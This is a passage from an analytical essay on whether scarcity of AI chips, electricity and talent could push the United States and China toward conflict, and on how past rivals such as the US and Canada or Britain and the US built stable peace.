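Developers need chips, electricity and skilled people to bring about AI-enabled abundance, and all three are scarce now. The prospect of abundance makes this scarcity worse, because people will pay more for chips today if they expect AI to produce more. A state that gets more chips than its rival may also start growing faster sooner and end up stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium in the nuclear era and argue that chips may come to define a nation's power, since AI agents running on them could do the work of a skilled workforce. States could therefore come into conflict over chips, electricity and skilled people even if they would happily share what AI later produces.

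### When dependence keeps the peace

Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals think it does, because trading partners lose more by fighting. Realists reply that a state relying on imports is vulnerable and may try to seize what it needs. In his review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, the political scientist Jack Snyder finds considerable evidence for both views.

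Dale Copeland tried to reconcile them in his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*. His trade expectations theory holds that a dependent state has good reason to stay at peace while it expects to keep access to foreign goods and markets. If it expects to lose that access, it may prefer war to decline.

Patrick Shea's review of Copeland's book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) discusses Copeland's numerical example. A state has an output of 100 if it never trades and 110 if it does. If it trades and then loses its supplier, its output falls to 85, because it has specialised and no longer makes some of what it needs. On these numbers, trading is worthwhile only if the state sees at least a 60% chance of keeping its access. If a state already depends on trade, and a war to secure supplies would leave it with 90 on average (a figure that is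 not Copeland's), it should fight when it puts the chance of continued access below 20%.

Shea objects that the fall to 85 is temporary because the state can rebuild its lost industries and return to 100, so a patient government should wait. His objection is weaker when a delay of a few years matters a lot. In the earlier growth example, a state that took off three years after its rival ended up with about half the rival's output.

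### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Copeland examines Japan in more detail than any other case. Its leaders wanted an economy that did not depend on other powers. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, which introduces an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, calls this self-reliance their main foreign policy priority. But Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States.

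As Japan's war in China went on, the United States restricted exports, first of materials for aircraft and then of metals. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Japan had perhaps two years' supply of oil in storage, and that supply shrank every month it waited. In December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and began a campaign to take Southeast Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

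Copeland argues that Japan went to war because it no longer expected to be able to buy what it needed. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the reviewers, thinks this account neglects domestic politics. Assassinations and other pressures had helped put uncompromising men in charge, and they were willing to start a war that many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have responded to the same embargo by giving up some of Japan's conquests. Fordham also points out that Copeland studies only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, which leaves out trading partners that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896.

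An embargo on chips should be less dangerous than one on oil. A fleet without oil stops within months, whereas a state that can't buy new chips falls behind but can keep its armed forces running on old ones for years.

### The chip trade in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it both eased and tightened its policy in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain licences that had previously been presumed refused. This made it possible to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. A condition in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount that goes to American customers. By May the government had approved the sale of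 272,000 older AI chips to four Chinese companies, according to licensing data described in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

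On 16 November the United States also limited Chinese access to rented computing power. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips through data centres in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. Judging by Nvidia's published specifications, that is roughly the power of 760 H200s. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that most shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence.

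China can restrict supplies too. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many saw as retaliation for chip controls. In April 2025 it added controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The pressure helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

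The two governments agreed a truce in late 2025, and China suspended the ban for a year. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027. Other licensing requirements and a ban on sales to American military users remain. The wider truce expires on 10 January 2027.

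By Copeland's reasoning, a two-month extension should do little to reassure anyone, because a company planning a factory or a data centre needs supplies for years. Longer promises have the commitment problem described earlier, since no American president can bind the next one to keep selling chips.

### Does denial make China weaker or less peaceful?

American controls seem to make it harder for China to compete. The Straits Times article says the November rule, if fully enforced, could hamper China's efforts to catch up in AI. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, had 5.3% of the world market for made-to-order chips in 2025, compared with 69.9% for the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*). In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia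 Herrero says stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" is very important for China.

But Beijing's import limits suggest that it is preparing to do without American chips. It is short of computing power yet has left 600,000 H200s in a warehouse, so it probably doubts that the supply will last. The state in Copeland's example similarly won't trade unless it is 60% sure of continued access. Beijing may also want to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips were already taking over the Chinese market by August.

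Self-reliance affects the risk of war in two opposite ways. Suppose that making its own chips would let the state in the example produce 95 after losing its supplier, instead of 85. It would no longer fight to secure supplies, because war would leave it with only 90. But if it fought over something else, it would now lose 15 in trade instead of 25. Self-reliance would similarly give China less reason to fight over chips, but also slightly less to lose by fighting over Taiwan.

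Trade as a whole still seems to matter a good deal to Beijing. On 17 November its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but a week later it extended the minerals suspension. Xi Jinping also met President Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, a courtesy that NDTV says broke nearly five decades of precedent. China's leaders may just be buying time until they depend less on the United States, but a government that had given up on trade would probably not have taken these steps.

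### Do Taiwan's chip plants deter an attack or invite one?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, though its exact share is hard to establish. BGR's *Not South Korea, Not The US* puts it above 90% but gives no source. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives a firmer figure, but it measures TSMC's share of the market for made-to-order chips of all kinds, including chips made at its plants abroad. In November 2026, TSMC still could not meet demand for its most advanced chips, according to a Chinese-language DIGITIMES report (2026).

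TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026), and its second Japanese plant will make chips only one step behind its best. But Taiwan's economy minister says that most advanced production will stay on the island, Infobae's *TSMC seguirá invirtiendo en Taiwán pese a su expansión internacional* (2026) reports.

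Some people call Taiwan's chip plants a "silicon shield". They argue that a war over Taiwan would wreck an industry China also relies on, and that the United States has a strong reason to defend the source of its best chips. Others think the plants make Taiwan a more tempting target.

An invader would have trouble using TSMC's chip plants even if it captured them intact. They rely on foreign machines, materials and software, and on thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. A more plausible motive for attack is to deny the plants to a rival. North American customers provided 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, according to BGR, and export controls already keep its best AI chips from China.

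Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI computing and adds 60 a year, 50 of them from Taiwan, while China has 20 and adds 10 a year from its own plants. In three years the United States will have 280 units to China's 50, a lead of 5.6 to one. If Taiwan's plants shut down today, the lead in three years will be 2.6 to one. A Chinese government that feared a decisive American advantage could see this as a benefit of war. American export controls make the net benefit larger because they reduce what China would lose if the plants shut down.

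That benefit is still small next to the harm China would likely suffer. A war with the United States could escalate to nuclear weapons, and it would disrupt China's trade in far more than AI chips. A blockade might also delay American AI by too little to matter. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, which was founded in 1987, so the company's plants are more likely to affect whether or when China attacks than to be its reason for wanting the island.

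Chip production in Arizona would reduce what China could gain by shutting down Taiwan's plants, because more of the American supply would survive. It would also give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan. Which effect is larger depends on whether Beijing mainly fears losing Taiwan or losing the AI race.

### Energy, memory and talent

Data centres also need a lot of electricity. Connecting one to the local grid may take years, often longer than building it. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which partly offsets China's shortage of chips. But neither country can take the other's power stations, and each can build more of its own without threatening anyone.

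American companies have built data centres in the Gulf to get cheap energy, which raises the risk of violence. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites there in 2026 showed how exposed they are. But the United States and China have some common interest in the region. At Shenzhen, Trump said that both countries wanted energy to keep flowing through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

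AI chips need fast memory, and nearly all of the most advanced kind comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. Even if shortages last until 2030, as some forecasts suggest, the obvious response is to pay more and build more plants. A war in Korea would cut off much of the supply, but no one is likely to start one over memory.

Governments compete for researchers mostly through visas and travel rules. Hendrycks and colleagues list easier immigration for AI scientists as one way to make the United States more competitive, but in September 2025 the US government put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. Earlier that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Such restrictions slow research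 and reduce the informal contacts that might correct false fears on both sides. States have killed nuclear scientists, but usually those of much weaker countries, and killing another great power's researchers would be very risky.

| Input | What force could achieve | Most plausible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips from Taiwan** | Slow a rival's AI, but probably not capture working plants | War over Taiwan, with chips as a secondary motive |
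| **Data centres in the Gulf** | Destroy some of an enemy's computing | Attacks during a war that has already begun |
| **Gallium, graphite and rare earths** | Little, since other countries can mine or refine them in time | Export bans and tariffs |
| **Electricity and memory** | Little, since states can build more capacity | High prices and commercial disputes |
| **Researchers** | Delay a small programme | Visa and travel restrictions |

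Of chips, energy and talent, only chips come close to the position of oil in 1941. A few plants within reach of one rival supply most of the chips the other needs, and neither rival could replace the plants quickly.

### Would growth end the scarcity?

AI might eventually help build chip plants and power stations much faster, but the extra chips and electricity wouldn't necessarily satisfy demand. A state with a million AI workers may still want another million if its rival has two million.

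Scarcity could also move from one input to another. Suppose AI computing needs chips, memory and electricity in fixed proportions. If the supply of chips grows tenfold, memory sixfold and electricity threefold, computing can only triple. Whoever controls spare electricity then has the leverage chipmakers had before. The next limit might be copper, land or the machines that make other machines.

The danger depends more on whether one state can cut another off for long than on whether something is scarce. In Copeland's example, a state that loses its supplier produces 15 units less each year than if it had never traded, until it has rebuilt its own industries. If rebuilding takes five years, the state loses 75 units in all. If AI cuts that to one year, it loses only 15 and has much less reason to fight. But if AI also speeds up its rival's growth fivefold, the rival may gain as much ground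 in that one year as it would have gained in five years without AI.

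## How have some states stopped fearing one another?

Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of the United States', a gap about as wide as the one that opened after ten years in the earlier example of unequal growth. Yet for most of the past century, very few Canadians expected the United States to conquer them. If rivals could come to see a lead in AI the way Canadians have seen this gap, they would have much less reason to attack or arm out of fear, whether or not abundance arrived.

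### Security communities

In 1957, the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues defined a security community as a group of people so integrated that there is "real assurance" its members will settle their disputes without fighting. An amalgamated security community has a common government, as the United States does. In a pluralistic one, the states stay independent but no longer expect or prepare for war with one another.

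Deutsch thought pluralistic communities were easier to create and keep than amalgamated ones. They needed governments with compatible political values that could respond to each other's needs quickly and without violence. Amalgamation required much more, including a shared way of life and people willing to support common institutions. He believed trade, migration, tourism and educational exchanges helped build trust, and he measured progress by their volume.

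Adler and Barnett's *Security Communities* (1998), a collection that revived the idea, objects that such counts leave out the social relations behind the exchanges. Its editors describe three stages. In the nascent stage, states cooperate for reasons such as a shared threat or gains from trade, and set up organisations to check that everyone keeps their promises. In the ascendant stage, they rely less on checking and begin to plan their forces together. In the mature stage, they leave their shared borders unfortified and leave each other out of their worst-case military plans. Other NATO members, for example, did not feel threatened when France insisted on an independent nuclear force in the 1960s.

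In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), Alexander Wendt argued that anarchy alone doesn't make states enemies. In his theory, states learn what to expect from each other through repeated gestures and responses, so those that have learned to fear each other could also learn not to. An essay on the website E-International Relations criticises Wendt for neglecting domestic politics, which can change a state's intentions regardless of what it has learned from other states.

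### The United States and Canada

The border between the United States and Canada was once heavily defended. After the War of 1812, both sides built forts and dug canals for warships. They came close to war over a Canadian rebellion, over the borders of Maine and Oregon, and during the American Civil War, when Britain hurried 14,000 troops to Quebec.

Both sides then stopped defending the border, for reasons that had little to do with friendship. In his chapter of Adler and Barnett's book, Sean Shore explains that Britain handed Canada's everyday defence to the new Canadian government in 1871, to save money and concentrate on Europe. Canada relied on the Royal Navy for emergencies and cut its military spending by two-thirds within five years. Americans disliked paying for a large peacetime army, and many expected Canada to join the United States voluntarily, so they saw no use for force.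 Washington had stopped spending money on its border forts by the mid-1870s, and soldiers at one of them, Fort Ontario, were playing lawn tennis by 1884.

Trust came afterwards. In 1880 the Canadian prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told a secret conference on imperial defence that war with the United States was "in the highest degree improbable" unless it arose from causes unconnected with Canada. During the First World War, Canada sent nearly half a million troops and almost all its heavy artillery to Europe, leaving itself defenceless against the still-neutral United States.

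A sense of shared identity came last. Around the time of that war, politicians on both sides began to contrast the undefended border with European militarism. In 1935 an American general asked Congress, in secret testimony, for an air base near the border, disguised as a stop for civilian flights. When the testimony became public, President Franklin Roosevelt rebuked him, and Canadians mostly laughed at the proposal.

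Trade can't explain the start of this process, because the United States had ended its trade agreement with Canada around the close of the Civil War. American exports to Canada were worth $44 million in 1876 and $800 million in 1920, so most of the growth came after Macdonald's testimony. Trade collapsed during the Great Depression, but fear of invasion did not return. Prosperity probably helped more by strengthening the sense of shared identity. About 930,000 Canadians moved to the United States between 1860 and 1900, many in search of work or land, and the two societies grew more alike.

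Scarcity may have done more than prosperity to begin easing fear between these states, since Britain, Canada and the United States all disarmed partly to save money. A government made rich by AI would have less reason to leave a border undefended.

Shore argues that Canada challenged the United States when its interests were at stake, as it did over the Alaskan boundary in 1903, and that Macdonald sounded reassured even in private. This answers the objection that Canada was too weak to do anything but hope for the best. Canadians still had some fear of their neighbour, however. In 1911 they rejected a trade agreement after its opponents warned that it would lead to annexation.

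### Britain and the rise of the United States

Britain's position was closer to that of a state falling behind in AI, because the United States was overtaking it. The American economy was about the same size as Britain's in 1870 and 2.3 times as large by 1913, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, but Britain did not fight to stop this.

In *How Enemies Become Friends*, a 2010 Carnegie Council talk, the political scientist Charles Kupchan describes how Britain and the United States reconciled. In 1895 the United States demanded a say in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused, and Congress began to talk of war. The Admiralty then told the cabinet that it didn't have enough ships to fight the United States, since Germany and Japan were also becoming naval powers. Britain agreed to arbitration.

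Surprised by this concession, the United States began to make some of its own. The two governments first dealt with fishing rights and distant borders, and left the Panama Canal and the Alaskan boundary until they trusted each other more. Britain supported the United States in its war with Spain in 1898. The British cabinet kept much of the early diplomacy secret because it feared an outcry if the public learned that the navy was leaving the western Atlantic. After 1898 it brought in business groups and the press, and writers who had treated the other country as an enemy began to call it a cousin. By about 1904 Britain was scrapping its plans for war with the United States.

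Britain could safely give way to the United States because the Americans mainly wanted to dominate their own hemisphere, and the Atlantic and the Royal Navy protected the British Isles. In the earlier model's terms, Britain expected a smaller share of the future but ran almost no risk of subjugation. It also made its concessions one at a time, and none shifted the balance of power very far. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage is in a much worse position, because it may have no ocean to protect it and may get only one chance to object.

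Kupchan found the same sequence in 20 cases going back to the thirteenth century, although about half of the attempts later failed. He concludes that economic ties did not matter, because trade followed once governments had settled their grievances, and in many cases it fell while relations improved. Britain and the United States already traded heavily in 1895, yet there was still talk of war. This is good evidence that trade doesn't start a reconciliation, but trade could still have made both governments more reluctant to fight once the talk became serious.

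### France and Germany after 1945

Germany invaded France three times between 1870 and 1940. After the Second World War, France wavered between keeping Germany weak and tying it into common institutions. In his chapter of Adler and Barnett's book, Ole Wæver cites the historian Alan Milward, who explains that France chose common institutions because the German threat would not go away and French officials had to look for a lasting solution.

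In 1950 France proposed a joint authority over French and West German coal and steel, the main materials of an arms industry. Jean Monnet, the French official who conceived the plan, had written in 1943 that if European states again protected themselves against each other, they would again need vast armies. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and the authority was working by 1952.

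Western Europe's economy had recovered somewhat before this agreement. Wæver thinks the fear that the region might not survive economically had probably faded by the end of the 1940s. But most of the long post-war boom came later. According to Times Higher Education's review of *How Enemies Become Friends*, Kupchan believes economic integration depended on an earlier political reconciliation.

The boom may have helped keep the peace by giving governments other things to do. From the 1960s, according to Wæver, members of the European Community largely stopped treating relations with each other as a security matter and worked on practical problems. This supports the abundance argument, because it is easier to bargain over shares when everyone is gaining. But Germany's recovery also gave it the means to rearm, and France could welcome that recovery partly because Germany was divided and American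 troops were stationed there.

### Which of these conditions could the United States and China meet?

Wæver warns that so much changed in Western Europe after 1945 that several theories can each explain the peace. Comparing the three cases helps to distinguish between these theories.

| Possible cause of peace | United States and Canada | Britain and the United States | France and Germany | United States and China today |
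|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A common enemy** | None when they stopped defending the border | Britain feared Germany, but the United States had less reason to | The Soviet Union | None, unless runaway AI counts |
| **A stronger protector** | Britain, for Canada | None | The United States | No state is strong enough |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Not yet invented | Not yet invented | France had none until 1960 | Both have them |
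| **Democracy** | Yes | Largely | Yes | No |
| **Trade** | Grew mostly afterwards | Already large before the 1895 crisis | Grew mostly afterwards | Large, but both restrict it |

Democracy is the only one of these that was present from the start in all three cases, which is discouraging for the United States and China. But Kupchan thinks democracy is unnecessary. Brazil and Argentina began their reconciliation in 1979 under military governments, and Indonesia made peace with Malaysia under Suharto, a dictator who killed hundreds of thousands of people. Kupchan thinks a state's ability to restrain itself and bind itself to its neighbours matters most.

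He adds two conditions that the United States and China would find harder to meet: compatible social orders and some common culture. According to a review of his book in The American Prospect, he thinks China won't become a stable ally simply by growing richer. Abundance might make the two societies more alike, as it seems to have done in North America, but it could also give each government the means to preserve its own system.

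Similar governments and a common enemy do not guarantee that two states will stay at peace. China and the Soviet Union shared an ideology and an opponent in the 1950s, and Kupchan thinks they got fairly far towards a stable peace, but by 1969 they were fighting on their border.

Nuclear deterrence and trade both discourage war between the United States and China because each side would lose so much by fighting. Both can work without trust, but they would not stop either side from worrying that AI might one day let the other fight a war with few losses. A shared fear of losing control of AI might give the two states some practice in cooperating, though in Europe the common enemy was an army that everyone could see.

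Kupchan's successful cases also began with a state that had too many enemies and chose to befriend one of them. A state losing an AI race might be just as desperate, but it could turn to sabotage instead of making concessions, an option Britain did not have in 1895.

### Can the fear come back?

Kupchan found that even a stable peace can fall apart, as the American union did in 1861. Adler and Barnett think the social forces that build a security community can also destroy it, mainly through a loss of trust.

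Since 2025 the United States has tested some of its oldest friendships. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out military or economic coercion to get Greenland, which is part of the kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally. He also said he would use "economic force" to make Canada part of the United States. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force.

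The damage so far is partial, judging by Adler and Barnett's signs of a mature community. Neither side has fortified the Canadian border. But The Globe and Mail reported in January 2026 that Canada's armed forces had modelled a response to an American invasion, although officials thought one unlikely. Such planning is weak evidence of damage by itself, because a Canadian officer was working on a similar plan in 1926 and the US Army studied a war with Britain and Canada until 1940. Political leaders took little notice of those plans. Roosevelt could end the alarm over the secret air base in 1935 by disowning it, but the recent talk of annexation came from the president himself.

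Allies also have reason to worry about relying on American AI. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government. A country that ran its hospitals, banks and air defences on American models could face the same kind of pressure on all of them at once, so its government might want its own AI even if it did not fear an invasion.

Abundance could make this worse. If American AI supplied 5% of an ally's output, losing access would cause a serious recession, but if it supplied 90%, the ally could hardly refuse any American demand.

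### Can states build trust as fast as AI shifts power?

Reconciliation can take less time than people suppose. Britain and the United States went from talk of war to scrapped war plans in about eight years, though they had already been at peace for eighty years. Macdonald gave his testimony nine years after Britain gave up Canada's everyday defence.

The difficulty is that power could shift a great deal in eight years. At its average rate between 1870 and 1913, the American economy would have gained about 17% on Britain's in that time. In the earlier example of unequal growth, the faster economy would be 6.4 times as large as the slower one after eight years, and it would take less than four years to match the whole American gain from 1870 to 1913.

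Trust grows slowly because a single year of good behaviour proves little. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is greedy, and that a greedy rival would behave well in 80% of years. The state would need to see 11 years of good behaviour to become 92% sure that its rival wanted only security, which was the level of trust it needed in the earlier example. If a greedy rival would behave well in 95% of years, the state would need to see 47. And if a greedy rival would always behave well until its AI was strong enough to win, the state could learn nothing from the peaceful years before then.

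More frequent tests could speed this up. If the two states faced a monthly test that a greedy rival would fail one time in five, 11 months would be enough. But each test would have to put something valuable at risk, as with Kydd's costly signals.

Some parts of a security community can be built quickly. The coal and steel authority took about two years from proposal to operation, and rivals could try something similar with chips or a joint laboratory for testing AI. But France and Germany had an outside power to protect them if the authority failed, and the United States and China would not. AI translation and cheap travel could multiply contacts between two societies, but Deutsch's critics would point out that more contact isn't the same as more trust. Transparency can also come quickly, as it did when satellites photographed Soviet missile sites, though states' reluctance to open their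 data centres would limit it.

Other parts can't be hurried much. It takes at least eight years to see whether an American policy survives three presidential elections. Canada's trust was credible partly because Canada had left itself open to attack during a world war and the United States had not taken advantage. Governments can't easily arrange an experience like that, and few would willingly leave themselves exposed to a rival's advanced AI.

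Postponing hard questions, which helped Britain and the United States, may also work badly with AI. Among the Iroquois, too, a nation with a grievance sometimes stayed away from the council for a year or two until the dispute cooled, and by Kupchan's account the five nations kept peace with each other for more than three centuries. The Alaska boundary did not move between 1896 and 1903, but a lead in AI might grow far larger in seven years.

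Rivals might therefore do better to make a power shift less dangerous while they learn to trust each other. Britain could wait to see how the United States would use its strength because the Atlantic and the Royal Navy kept Britain safe. Second-strike forces could protect a state falling behind in AI in the same way, provided they stayed secure until the rivals had learned to trust each other.
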